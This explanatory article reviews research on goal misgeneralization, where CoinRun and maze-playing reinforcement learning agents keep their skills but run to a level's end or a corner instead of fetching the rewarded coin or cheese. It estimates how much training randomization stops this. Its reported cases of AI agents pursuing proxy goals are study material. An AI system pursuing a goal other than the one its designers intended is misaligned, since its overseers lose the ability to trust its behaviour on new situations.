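# How much random goal placement stops game-playing agents from learning proxy goals

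## What is a proxy goal, and what does it mean to randomize where the object is placed?

Goal misgeneralization happens when a machine learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps from the left end of a level to the right, past saws and enemies, to pick up a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right end, often missing the coin.

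The obvious remedy is to also move the coin during training, and it often works. The amount of randomization needed varies by game. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made a large difference, while in some maze games agents kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels broke the usual pattern.

### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning an agent, here a neural network playing a game, learns by trial and error from a number called the reward. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a small image of the screen, and picks an action. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability, depending on what the agent observes. One attempt at one level is an episode, and the return is the reward collected over the episode, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive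 steps, then

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Langosco and colleagues used γ = 0.999. A coin worth 10 then counts for about 9.5 if the agent reaches it after 50 steps and about 6.1 after 500, which is roughly the range of times a good player needs for a CoinRun level. So a detour costs something even if the agent gets the coin in the end.

Most of these experiments train the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent plays a batch of episodes while a second output of the network, the critic, estimates how much return to expect from each situation. PPO then makes the actions that turned out better than the estimate more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on how far the policy can shift in one update. PPO uses only observations, actions and rewards, with no separate instruction to pursue the coin, so any policy that reliably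 collects the reward is sufficient.

### The two games

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a game built to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates each level from a random number, a technique known as procedural generation, so the supply of levels is practically endless. The program first picks one of three difficulty settings, which governs how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how many obstacles they contain. The character starts at the far left and the coin lies at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The coin is the only source of reward, and the episode ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 steps.

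*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a collection of 16 procedurally generated games, for the same purpose. It includes a later version of CoinRun in which the coin gives a reward of 10. Another Procgen game, Maze, puts a mouse in a randomly generated maze, from 3×3 to 25×25 in size, with a single piece of cheese. The mouse can move up, down, left or right. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, which also gives a reward of 10, or when time runs out.

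In the ordinary version of CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, next to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and changed only the test levels, where they placed the coin at a random spot that the character could reach. In the ordinary version of Maze, the cheese can be anywhere, so they changed the training levels instead, fixing the cheese in the upper right corner, and tested on ordinary levels.

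In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the observations blanked out to find out what score is trivially achievable in each game. In CoinRun, this baseline is 5 out of 10. The reward for a level is either 10 or 0, so an agent can get the coin in about half of the levels without seeing anything, presumably by running and jumping to the right.

### What the agents did when the object moved

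By default, Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, and by the end of training it reliably reached the coin. In the test levels, it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end wall, even though reaching the end without the coin brings no reward and does not finish the episode. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* with the same outcome. In their *coinrun videos*, the agent gets past the monsters, reaches the end, and stays there without reward until time runs out.

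Such an agent sometimes collects a coin that lies in its path. To see whether this was accidental, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and tested the agent again over 1,000 episodes. Its average reward was nearly identical, which is good evidence that seeing the coin had little to do with picking it up.

The maze agents behaved the same way. When the cheese was somewhere else in the maze, the mouse went to the upper right corner.

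### Intended goals, proxy goals and plain incompetence

The intended goal in these games is the one the agent is rewarded for in training, which is reaching the coin or the cheese. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training, such as reaching the end of the level or the corner of the maze. Goal misgeneralization happens when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal.

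Calling something an agent's goal describes how the agent behaves. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the network to represent a goal or desire anything, so several descriptions may fit the same agent. "Run to the right" and "run to the wall" predict the same behavior in a CoinRun level that ends in a wall. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. "Reach the end of the level" is accurate enough for most purposes, but it is the experimenters' summary of the agent's behavior, and they could always find a new kind of test level where it is slightly wrong.

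An agent can also do badly because of a capability failure, meaning that it no longer plays well. It dies, gets stuck or wanders about, and reaches neither the object nor the place where the object used to be. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues produce a capability failure by changing the contrast of the images that the CoinRun agent receives. Shah and colleagues flipped the observations of an agent in a three-dimensional game upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. If an agent dies at the first saw, we can't tell what it would have done at the coin. Because capability failures also lower the reward on test levels, a low average reward alone cannot show that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

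Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a calculation that compares two probabilities for the path an agent followed through a level. The first is how probable the path would be for an agent heading toward some goal, averaged over all the goals it might have. The second is how probable it would be for a simple mechanism that reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it, averaged over all such mechanisms. If the reward is low and the first probability is larger, the case counts as goal misgeneralization. They tried this on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. A path to the goal's old position came out as goal-directed with probability 0.9999, and a path of mostly random steps with probability 0.07. These paths were about as clear-cut as such cases can be, and the researchers concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they instead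 counted how often an agent missed the coin and reached the end, and how often it died or got stuck.

### The reward was right all along

The CoinRun agent receives its reward if and only if it collects the coin, so the reward function, the rule that assigns the rewards, is not to blame when the agent learns a different goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the game for this reason, as a case where an agent learned the wrong goal although the designers had specified the right one. If a programmer had carelessly given 10 points for touching the end wall, an agent that ran past the coin would get full marks, and the programmer would be at fault. The agents in these experiments score poorly on the test levels under the same rule that was used to train them.

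As long as the coin lies against the end wall, the careless rule and the correct one give the same 10 points at almost the same moment, so training under either would produce much the same record of observations, actions and rewards. The correct rule is better only on levels that the agent never plays. One could fairly object that the designers chose the right rule but failed to communicate it. Langosco and colleagues come close to this view when they describe their CoinRun and Maze environments as underspecified. The training levels leave open which feature of the screen the reward depends on, and the agent's built-in biases determine which one it learns to pursue. On either description, the designers have to change the levels, because rewriting the reward function would not help.

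### Why more levels of the same kind do not help

Variety in the training levels does improve an agent's skill. In the original CoinRun study, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels. With only 100 training levels, the better of their two main network designs solved 99% of those levels but 67% of new ones, so it had evidently learned much that was true only of the levels it trained on. When trained on an unlimited supply of levels, the same design solved 98% of new ones.

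But the new levels came from the same generator as the old ones, so the coin was at the far right in those too. An agent that runs to the end and an agent that pursues the coin would both score close to 98%, so the test measured skill well but could not have detected a proxy goal.

The same holds for training. A new arrangement of saws and platforms gives the agent more practice with saws and platforms, but if the coin is always at the end, the agent gets no reason to prefer the coin to the end, even from a hundred thousand levels. Large numbers of levels are even a precondition for the problem, as Langosco and colleagues point out, because without them an agent tends to memorize sequences of moves and fails when anything changes, instead of becoming skilled enough to pursue the wrong goal well.

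### Levels that tell the two goals apart

The agent needs distinguishing levels, in which pursuing the proxy goal can earn clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines these levels formally by comparing the best policies for the two goals. One of its test environments is a 13×13-cell maze, modeled on the Procgen maze, in which the cheese usually sits in the top left corner.

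When the cheese is in that corner, the level is non-distinguishing. The shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese, so a mouse that seeks only the corner gets the same reward as one that seeks the cheese.

Suppose the cheese is instead near the bottom right, and the mouse has open paths to both the cheese and the top left corner. The mouse earns the full reward if it goes to the cheese and nothing if it goes to the corner and stays there. This level is distinguishing, so an agent that plays it during training has an incentive to go to the cheese.

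Moving the object does not always make a distinguishing level. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, no policy earns any reward, so the level does not distinguish the two goals. The definition refers to what pursuing the proxy *can* earn because an agent pursuing the proxy may still get the reward by accident. For example, a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level may lie where a character running to the right will bump into it.

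### Two ways to move the object

Experimenters have varied the object's position in two ways. One is to place the object at random, anywhere in the level, in a small share of training levels and keep it in its usual spot in the rest. This share is called the randomized fraction, written α. At α = 1%, about 1,000 of 100,000 training levels have a randomly placed object. The share of distinguishing levels is slightly below α because random placement sometimes puts the object out of reach or, occasionally, in its usual spot.

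The other way is to vary the object's position in every level, but only within a limited area called the placement region. In a maze, this might be a block of 5×5 cells in the upper right corner. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues used strips of different widths at the right-hand end, such as the last 20% of the level. A wider region allows the object to be farther from its usual spot.

The two methods give the agent different evidence. Randomizing a small fraction of levels produces a few in which the two goals can be far apart, so an agent pursuing the proxy may miss the object altogether, while randomizing within a small region produces many levels in which the goals are slightly apart. If the cheese is somewhere in a 5×5 corner block, a mouse that runs to the exact corner and stops will usually miss it, so this method rules out the crudest version of the proxy goal. It doesn't rule out a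 more flexible version, because a mouse that runs to the corner and then looks around will do nearly as well as one that seeks the cheese from the start.

For either method, the threshold is the smallest tested fraction or region at which agents mostly pursue the intended goal on test levels. It depends on which values the experimenters tried and how they define "mostly". The two methods' thresholds are not interchangeable, even when both are percentages. If the placement region covers the last 20% of a CoinRun level, the agent never sees a coin in the first 80% of any training level. If 20% of training levels are randomized instead, the agent sees the coin at the far end in about 80% of levels, and in the remaining levels it could be anywhere.

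## What happened when a few percent of CoinRun levels had a randomly placed coin?

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the fraction of levels with a randomly placed coin, to find out how much randomization it takes to stop agents from running past the coin. At 2%, agents already ran past it much less often, and larger fractions reduced the failure further.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues first reported this experiment in 2021, in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the older name "objective robustness failure" for goal misgeneralization. Their 2022 paper has a revised graph of the same experiment. They counted failures differently in the two versions, which affects how much one can conclude from the drop at 2%.

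### The agents and their training

Each agent had the group's usual training, 200 million steps of PPO on 100,000 levels, on Procgen's hard setting. Its network passes the image through a stack of convolutional layers, which pick out local visual patterns, and then splits into the policy and the critic. The design comes from IMPALA, a 2018 system for training agents on many machines at once, but Koch and colleagues left out the recurrent part, which works as a memory, and gave the agent only the current image, without the few frames before it. If the agent runs past a coin and the coin scrolls out of view, the network keeps no record of it.

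Training for 200 million steps gives the agent an average of 2,000 steps per level. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so the agent plays each level at least twice on average. If a typical episode takes 200 steps, the agent plays each level about ten times, for a total of about a million episodes. One training run took roughly 30 hours on a V100, a graphics processor common in research at the time.

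In the 2021 version, the coin was placed randomly in 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of levels. The 2022 version no longer lists the percentages, but the horizontal axis of its graph runs to 20%, so it probably includes at least one above 11%.

Langosco and colleagues kept the test conditions out of training in nearly all their other experiments, and they name this one as the exception. Only the agent trained with no randomly placed coins is tested on a kind of level it hasn't seen. An agent trained with random placement in 2% of levels has already seen a couple of thousand of them, so its test score measures how much it learned from a rare part of its training.

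### Fewer agents ran past the coin

The researchers counted an episode as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end, and as a capability failure if it reached neither. In the remaining episodes, the agent collected the coin, whether or not it was aiming for it.

Goal misgeneralization dropped sharply when the share of levels with a randomly placed coin rose from 0% to 2%, and it became rarer still as the share grew. Langosco and colleagues plot the rates but don't give the percentages in their text, which describes the result at 2% only as a great improvement. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021; jbkjr is Jack Koch's username) presented the project on LessWrong, a discussion forum. A commenter there, adamShimi, made a rough estimate from the graph that 2% randomization had divided the frequency of the failure by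 three.

Neither version gives the number of training runs behind each point. In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues say that the agents consistently pursued the wrong goal across ten random initializations, but this is a general remark introducing all their experiments. They don't say whether they repeated the training ten times at 2% or 3%. Their phrase for this experiment, "a series of agents", would fit a single run per fraction. Five single runs would have taken about 150 GPU hours, and ten runs at each of the five fractions about 1,500.

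If there was only one run per fraction, luck could have shifted any single result, but it is a poor explanation for the overall drop. If the agent at 2% had just been lucky, the agents at 3% and 6% should have run past the coin about as often as the agent at 0%, and they didn't. Luck could more easily explain a small difference between neighboring fractions, such as 2% and 3%.

### Coins collected by accident

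Accidental pickups are common because CoinRun levels are much longer than they are high, so a character crossing one passes close to a large share of the possible coin positions. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a scripted character that only ran and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.5% of randomized levels. An agent that gets the coin more than half the time may therefore not have learned to seek it.

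For the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues therefore added a baseline by measuring how often an agent picked up a coin it could not see. The graph shows the corresponding failure rate, which is the rate to expect from an agent that ignores the coin.

Suppose an agent runs past the coin to the end in 40% of the test levels. If an agent that ignores the coin would also do this in 40% of them, the result is no sign that the first agent goes for the coin. Only by assuming that a coin-ignoring agent would fail every time could someone conclude from the 40% that this agent goes for the coin more often than not.

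The baseline also gives a rough way to translate failure rates into behavior. Let m be the rate at which a coin-ignoring agent runs past the coin to the end, and f the same rate for the trained agent. Assume that the trained agent goes for the coin in a share q of the levels and always gets it, and that it ignores the coin in the others. Then

f = (1 − q) × m, and so q = 1 − f/m.

On this simple model, if an agent's failure rate f is a third of the rate m for an agent that ignores the coin, then q is 2/3, so the agent goes for the coin in about two thirds of the levels. In the rest, it still behaves as if the coin were not there. The model is crude, since a real agent may die on the way to a coin, or may go for nearby coins and ignore those that need a detour.

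Even the agent trained at 0% failed slightly less often than the baseline, perhaps because the coin attracts the agent a little without any randomization. Every successful training episode ended with the character touching a coin, so the network may plausibly have learned to detect coins, with some influence on its actions. jbkjr and Langosco looked for such an influence inside a network trained on ordinary CoinRun. They concluded that the network was sensitive to the coin in some way, but could not work out how. They also followed the critic's estimate through one episode with a randomly placed coin. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it clearly rose much more when the agent was about to reach the end wall.

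This is weak evidence about what the agent does, because the critic does not choose the actions. Jacob Hilton, who had helped develop the tools used to analyze the network, also pointed out in the comments that the network came from the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different.

Confusion could also explain the gap between the 0% agent and the baseline. A coin in an unfamiliar place might confuse the agent and make it get stuck more often. It would then reach the end less often, which would lower its rate of goal misgeneralization even if it collected no more coins. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their replication, the average reward barely changed, so any attraction to the coin is probably small.

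### The 2021 and 2022 versions count failures on different levels

In the 2021 version, Koch and colleagues counted both kinds of failure on the same test levels, all of which had a randomly placed coin. Every episode was a goal misgeneralization, a capability failure or a success, so the percentage of episodes in which the agent got the coin is 100% minus the two failure rates.

In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues still counted goal misgeneralization on the randomized test levels, but they counted capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. The two curves now describe different episodes, so subtracting both from 100% no longer gives the success rate.

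An invented example shows why this matters. Each of two agents plays 100 randomized test levels:

| | Gets the coin | Runs past it to the end | Dies or gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained at 0% | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| Agent trained at 2% | 55 | 15 | 30 |

Goal misgeneralization has fallen from 40% to 15%, but the second agent collects no more coins than the first because it dies in levels where the first would have run to the end. A graph of the 2021 kind would show this as a rise in capability failures from 5% to 30%. A graph of the 2022 kind might show no rise, because the second agent could still play ordinary levels well.

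In the comments on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi noted that capability failures had become more frequent as the share of levels with a randomly placed coin grew, and asked how the researchers interpreted this. He suggested that a few random coins might be enough to teach the agent to do something more complicated than run right, but not enough to make it good at it. Nobody replied in the thread.

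Another possible explanation is that the additional deaths result from pursuing the intended goal. A coin in the middle of a level may lie next to a saw or a monster that the character could otherwise have jumped over. Fetching it is dangerous even for a skilled player, and an agent that only heads for the end never takes that risk.

If capability failures on randomized levels come from a lack of practice, they should become rarer again as the fraction of randomized levels grows and the agent gets more practice. If they happen because the coins are in dangerous places, they should level off. The 2022 measure does little to distinguish these explanations, because at small fractions nearly all the levels on which it counts capability failures have the coin at the end.

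The 2022 measure shows whether randomization makes the agent worse at the ordinary game. This matters because a designer might hesitate to move the coin if doing so made the agent less skilled. But reporting capability failures on both kinds of levels would have been better.

Deaths probably don't account for the whole drop at 2%. If they did, the rate of capability failures on the test levels would have risen by two thirds of the original rate of goal misgeneralization, and that rise would have been the most striking feature of the 2021 graph. adamShimi noticed both changes and still took the result to mean that CoinRun agents learn the real objective from very few examples. The drop is therefore probably mostly due to agents now collecting the coin, and partly due to deaths. Because of those deaths, the estimate that agents go for the coin in about two thirds of the levels may be a little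 too high or too low.

### How many levels is 2%?

Randomly placing the coin in 2% of 100,000 training levels affects about 2,000 levels. Only the ones where an agent running to the right misses the coin train it to behave differently.

Langosco and colleagues do not give a value for their baseline, so this estimate uses the scripted runner that got 55.5% of the coins. It missed the coin in 44.5% of levels, which would be about 900 out of 2,000. This estimate is probably high. The scripted runner ignored obstacles, so in some levels it must have died or got stuck before reaching the coin. A skilled agent running to the right would have got further and collected more coins. Armstrong and colleagues also note that their scores differ considerably from those in the 2022 graph, which one of the graph's creators attributed to a different baseline. The true number could well be several hundred.

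The same calculation for the other fractions in the 2021 version gives:

| Randomized fraction | Levels with a random coin | Levels in which running right misses it (high estimate) | Average training reward for always running right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 900 | 9.91 |
| 3% | 3,000 | 1,300 | 9.87 |
| 6% | 6,000 | 2,700 | 9.73 |
| 11% | 11,000 | 4,900 | 9.51 |

The last column assumes that the agent gets the coin in all the other levels, for a reward of 10. At 2%, an agent that always runs to the right averages less than a tenth of a point below a perfect one. The two would be hard to tell apart from average training reward alone, because ordinary deaths could easily lower the average by more than that. Yet at 2% the agents' behavior in the test levels had already changed a great deal.

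Levels with a randomly placed coin make up a larger share of training time steps than of episodes, because an agent that misses the coin stays at the end of the level until time runs out, unless it dies or turns back. If 2% of levels have a random coin, about 20 of every 1,000 training episodes will have one, and an agent that runs to the right will miss it in at most 9 of them. If each miss lasts 1,000 steps and every other episode lasts 200, those 9 episodes account for 9,000 of about 207,000 steps, or a little over 4%. But the agent spends most of that time at the end wall with the coin far behind it, so few of the additional steps give it any information about coins.

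### Is the coin's position fixed for each level?

The figure of 2,000 levels assumes that the program determines once per level whether to move the coin. It might instead do so each time the agent plays the level. With about a million episodes per training run, about 20,000 would have a randomly placed coin either way, but they would be confined to the same 2,000 levels in the first case and spread over many more in the second.

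If the program decides once per level whether to place the coin randomly, the 20,000 episodes with random coins are repeats of the same 2,000 levels, about ten plays of each. An agent could in principle memorize some of these levels and still run past the coin everywhere else. If the program decides anew for each episode, the random coins appear in about 18,000 different levels rather than 2,000. Memorizing would then help little, because the same level usually has its coin at the end when the agent plays it again.

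The wording of the 2022 version suggests that whether to randomize the coin was decided once per level. Langosco and colleagues refer to the share of "training levels" with random coins, and label the horizontal axis as the probability of "a level with randomized coin". Procgen's design also makes this more likely, because if the coin's position depends on the same random number as the rest of the level, it will be the same on every visit. But Koch and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the coin was in a random place a certain percentage "of the time", which could refer to levels or to visits.

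adamShimi also asked whether the random coins were scattered through the training or came in a block at the beginning or the end. This would make a difference, because an agent that met all its random coins at the beginning would have a long time afterwards in which running to the right always worked. The thread has no answer to this either. The word "probability" on the 2022 axis suggests that chance decided which levels had a random coin, in which case the agent would have met them throughout.

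### Why 2% is only an upper bound

The researchers tested no fraction between 0% and 2%, and the largest change in behavior happened somewhere in that gap. The agents may have needed all 2,000 randomized levels to change that much, or 1,000 levels (1%) or even 100 (0.1%) may have been enough. Running to the right would miss the coin in at most about 450 of the 1,000 levels and about 45 of the 100. No measurements show that the failure rate fell evenly between 0% and 2%, as a line joining the two points on a graph would suggest. The rate could have stayed high until 1.5% and then dropped sharply, or it could have dropped sharply just above 0% and changed little after that.

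So 2% is the threshold only among the fractions tested, and only by a lenient standard. If the agent has to go for the coin in more than half of the levels, the estimated two thirds at 2% randomization is enough, and the true threshold is 2% or less. A standard of at least 90% would require the failure rate to fall to a tenth of the baseline. At 2% it fell only to about a third, and more randomization continued to help, so the threshold for this standard is above 2%.

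Finding the lower end would take a modest amount of compute. Five training runs at each of four smaller fractions, say 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1%, would take about 600 GPU hours on the original experiment's hardware. The repeated runs would also show how much agents trained at the same fraction differ.

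## What happened when the object could appear anywhere in a wider region?

In mazes, agents kept relying on the corner even when the cheese could be several squares away from it, and stopped only when the cheese could appear across quite a large region. In CoinRun, agents learned to go for coins anywhere after training with coins in only the last 20% of the level.

Both results concern positions where the agents had little or no practice, whereas the agents trained with 2% randomization had already encountered coins all over the level. If an agent has only found coins near the end wall, whether it fetches one near the start depends on how far it generalizes what it learned near the wall.

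### Cheese in a growing corner of the maze

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on mazes with the cheese at a random spot inside a square block in the upper right corner. The smallest block was a single square, as in their original maze experiment, and the largest had a side length of 16. They then tested the agents on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and plotted average reward on the training and test mazes against block size.

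The agents earned more reward on the test mazes as the region grew. But they kept using location as a proxy "until the region is quite large", which the researchers found somewhat surprising. The researchers do not define "quite large", and they show the rewards only as curves on a graph.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the trained networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* and listed 15 of them, one for each block size from 1 to 15. Each point on the graph may therefore come from a single training run, so small differences between neighboring sizes mean little.

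### How often the 5×5 agent went for the cheese

These mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the corner start out the same and usually split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and an observer cannot tell from the mouse's behavior which of the two it is heading for.

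Mini and colleagues ran the agent trained on 5×5 blocks in 10,000 random mazes. They discarded the mazes without a decision square and those with the cheese inside the 5×5 corner, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these. In the rest of these, it headed for the corner or, in some mazes, reached neither.

By the lenient standard of succeeding more than half the time, the 5×5 agent already pursues the intended goal. The agents trained on 1×1 and 2×2 blocks did not pursue cheese outside the 5×5 corner, so the threshold by this standard is a block size of 3, 4 or 5. A 90% standard would put the threshold above 5. "Quite large" probably refers to the block size at which the remaining failures became rare.

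The 71.4% is an average over mazes of very different sizes. In a 7×7 maze, cheese outside the 5×5 corner is still close to it. In a 25×25 maze, the cheese may be more than 20 squares away. The agent probably did worse in mazes that large, because it went for the cheese less often the farther the cheese was from the corner.

The average reward on all test mazes makes the agent look better than this. The 4,761 discarded mazes include all those in which a mouse can pick up the cheese on its way to the corner. A mouse that ignores cheese altogether could therefore earn up to about 4.8 out of 10 on fully randomized mazes. If the 5×5 agent always got the cheese in the discarded mazes, its average reward would be

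10 × (0.476 + 0.524 × 0.714) ≈ 8.5.

So an agent that gives up the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it has to choose may still score 8.5. The test reward must be very close to 10 to conclude that the corner no longer influences the agent.

Mini and colleagues also looked at whether the corner mattered at all for the 13 agents trained on blocks of size 3 to 15. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measured quantities, to predict whether the mouse reached the cheese. The quantities were the distance from the cheese to the top right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The regression gives each quantity a coefficient, and a negative coefficient means the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when that quantity was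 larger, with the other two held constant.

The coefficient for the distance to the top right square was negative for all 13 agents. It ranged from −1.2 to −2.3 and did not shrink as the blocks grew, with −1.4 for the 4×4 agent and −1.7 for the 15×15 agent. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact magnitudes. The sign is more reliable, and it indicates that even the 15×15 agent was less likely to reach cheese far from the corner.

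This is compatible with the rising test reward. Suppose the 15×15 agent misses the cheese in only 3% of mazes, and in nearly all of these the cheese is far from the corner. The coefficient would be strongly negative because the failures are concentrated in those mazes, but the reward would still be high because there are few failures. Location seems to have kept some influence up to the largest blocks, but it changed the outcome in fewer mazes as the blocks grew.

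### A narrow region is not a small fraction

With a 5×5 block, the cheese is away from its usual spot in nearly every level, even though the block covers only 4% of a 25×25 maze. Placing the cheese at random in 4% of levels would leave it in its usual spot in the rest.

If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a c×c block, it is on the exact corner square in 1 out of c² levels. The share of levels in which it is somewhere else is therefore

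1 − 1/c².

The cheese is off the corner in 75% of levels for c = 2 and 96% for c = 5. These figures are approximate because the program puts the cheese only on open squares, not walls. The four squares of a 2×2 block cannot all be open, since they would form a loop. If the corner square is open, at most two others are, so the cheese is off the corner in at most two thirds of levels instead of 75%. The correction is small in a 5×5 block. Even if only 12 of the 25 squares are open, the cheese is off the corner in 11 of 12 levels, or 92%.

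The table gives figures for several block sizes, ignoring walls. The distance is the average number of squares, across plus down, between the cheese and the corner, which equals c − 1.

| Block size | Cheese off the exact corner | Average distance from the corner | Share of a 25×25 maze covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1×1 | 0% | 0 | 0.2% |
| 2×2 | 75% | 1 | 0.6% |
| 5×5 | 96% | 4 | 4% |
| 10×10 | 99% | 9 | 16% |
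| 15×15 | 99.6% | 14 | 36% |

The 5×5 block moves the cheese an average of four squares from the corner. In mazes of the same size, randomizing 2% of levels moves it about half a square on average, because the cheese averages 24 squares from the corner in the randomized levels and is exactly at the corner in the other 98%. By this measure, the block is about eight times as much randomization. But it never puts the cheese more than 8 squares from the corner, while 2% randomization sometimes puts it 40 squares away.

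With a 5×5 block, the mouse can still go to the corner and then look around, because the block covers only 4% of the maze. A 15×15 block covers 36%, so the mouse has to look at the cheese much earlier to choose the right path. This would explain why location remained useful until the block was large, even though the exact corner was a poor guess from size 2 onward.

The range of maze sizes makes these results harder to interpret. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25, and a 5×5 block covers the whole of a 3×3 or 5×5 maze. If the program generates each of the twelve odd sizes equally often, the cheese could appear anywhere in about 17% of the 5×5 agent's training mazes and 58% of the 15×15 agent's. Widening the region therefore changes both how far the cheese moves in large mazes and how many small mazes are fully randomized. An agent might have learned to seek cheese in small mazes and carried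 this over to large ones. Training only on 25×25 mazes would remove the ambiguity.

### Coins in the last fifth of a CoinRun level

Shah and colleagues changed CoinRun to let them set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length. The program dropped the coin at that position, and it fell until it landed on something solid. For each region, the researchers chose a starting point, and the program picked with equal probability from positions spaced 10% apart between that point and the end of the level. When the region was the last 20% of the level, the coin could be at 80, 90 or 100% of the level's length, so it was away from its usual spot in about two thirds of the training levels.

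The researchers trained the agents with V-MPO, a method that, like PPO, learns from the agent's recent play and limits how far the policy can change in one update. V-MPO makes the better half of the actions in each batch more likely, with the most weight on the best ones. The network also had an LSTM, a component that gave it memory. The agents trained on almost 100 million levels, a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues had used, and the researchers tested them on other levels.

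The results are averages over 10 training runs. From each run, Shah and colleagues kept the version of the network with the highest average reward in periodic evaluations during training and tested it for 1,000 episodes. They do not say whether those evaluations used the training strip or a wider one. Using a wider strip would have favored versions that happened to go for coins in new places, which would have made the agents look better. This selection could not have created the whole effect, because the agent trained with the coin always at the end was selected the same way and still did poorly.

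Shah and colleagues varied the strip where the coin could appear separately in training and in testing, and reported the average score for each combination in a grid. Unlike the fixed-coin agent, the agents trained on wider strips coped with changes in the coin's position. They single out the agent trained with coins in the last 20% of each level, which generalized to coins anywhere. They conclude that "even mild diversity in coin position" during training is enough for an agent to learn the desired goal. According to the grid's caption, the training strip is on the horizontal axis and the fixed-coin agent is in the top row, which cannot both be right.

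The *coinrun videos* show the same thing in individual episodes. The agent trained on the last 20% gets the coin wherever it is and still dodges the obstacles. The researchers selected these videos at random, so they are better evidence of typical behavior than the cherry-picked ones on the main page of Shah and colleagues' project.

The fixed-coin agent's reward barely changed in the invisible-coin test. With 1,000 episodes and a success rate around one half, chance shifts a run's success rate by about 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over 10 runs reduces this further. The test would therefore probably have detected an attraction to the coin that affected more than a few percent of episodes. Shah and colleagues report this test only for the fixed-coin agent. For the agent trained on the last 20%, hiding the coin should lower the score to the accidental rate, and that drop would show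 directly that the agent was steering by the coin.

The strip also costs a character that just runs to the right far more than a small randomized fraction does. The scripted runner of Armstrong and colleagues missed 44.5% of coins placed at random over the whole level. If it misses the same share of the coins at 80 and 90%, it goes without reward in

2/3 × 44.5% ≈ 30%

of the training levels, for an average reward of about 7 out of 10. The strip therefore takes away up to 3 points, where 2% randomization took away less than a tenth of a point. The true loss is probably smaller than 3 points, because a skilled agent gets further than the scripted runner, and because a coin that drops onto the ground is more likely to lie in the runner's way than one placed in any reachable spot. But even if the loss were only a third as large, it would be ten times the loss at 2%.

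As expected, the agents stopped running past coins near the end of the level. Surprisingly, they also went for coins in the first 80% of the level, where they had never seen one in training and so had never been punished for ignoring one.

### Why did a narrow region work in CoinRun and not in the maze?

The two groups set up their experiments so differently that the game itself may not be the only reason for the different results.

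| | Maze | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Learning method | PPO | V-MPO |
| Memory | None | LSTM |
| Training levels | 100,000 | Almost 100 million |
| Training runs per region | Apparently one | 10 |
| What the agent sees | The whole maze | The part of the level around the character |

Shah and colleagues' fixed-coin agent had memory, V-MPO and a huge number of levels and still ran past the coin, so these are not enough on their own. They might help once the coin's position varies. With almost 100 million levels, for example, the agent sees coins near the end against far more varied backgrounds, which could make it better at recognizing a coin somewhere new.

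The results may also be more similar than their descriptions. Langosco and colleagues looked for the region size at which agents no longer used location, while Shah and colleagues asked whether agents coped with coins in new positions. An agent that gets the object in 85% of test levels, as the 5×5 maze agent may have done, could cope with new positions and still use location.

If the difference is real, one possible explanation is how far the object moves from its training positions. Distance within the level explains little, because it is similar in both games. A 5×5 block spans a fifth of the width of a 25×25 maze, and the CoinRun strip is a fifth of the level's length, so in both games the object can appear up to four fifths of the level away from where it was in the larger training levels. Distance on the screen is a better candidate. CoinRun's view follows the character, so a coin a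 few steps ahead looks much the same at 40% of the level as at 85%. The maze agent always sees the whole maze, so cheese at the bottom left appears in a part of the image where it never was during training on large mazes.

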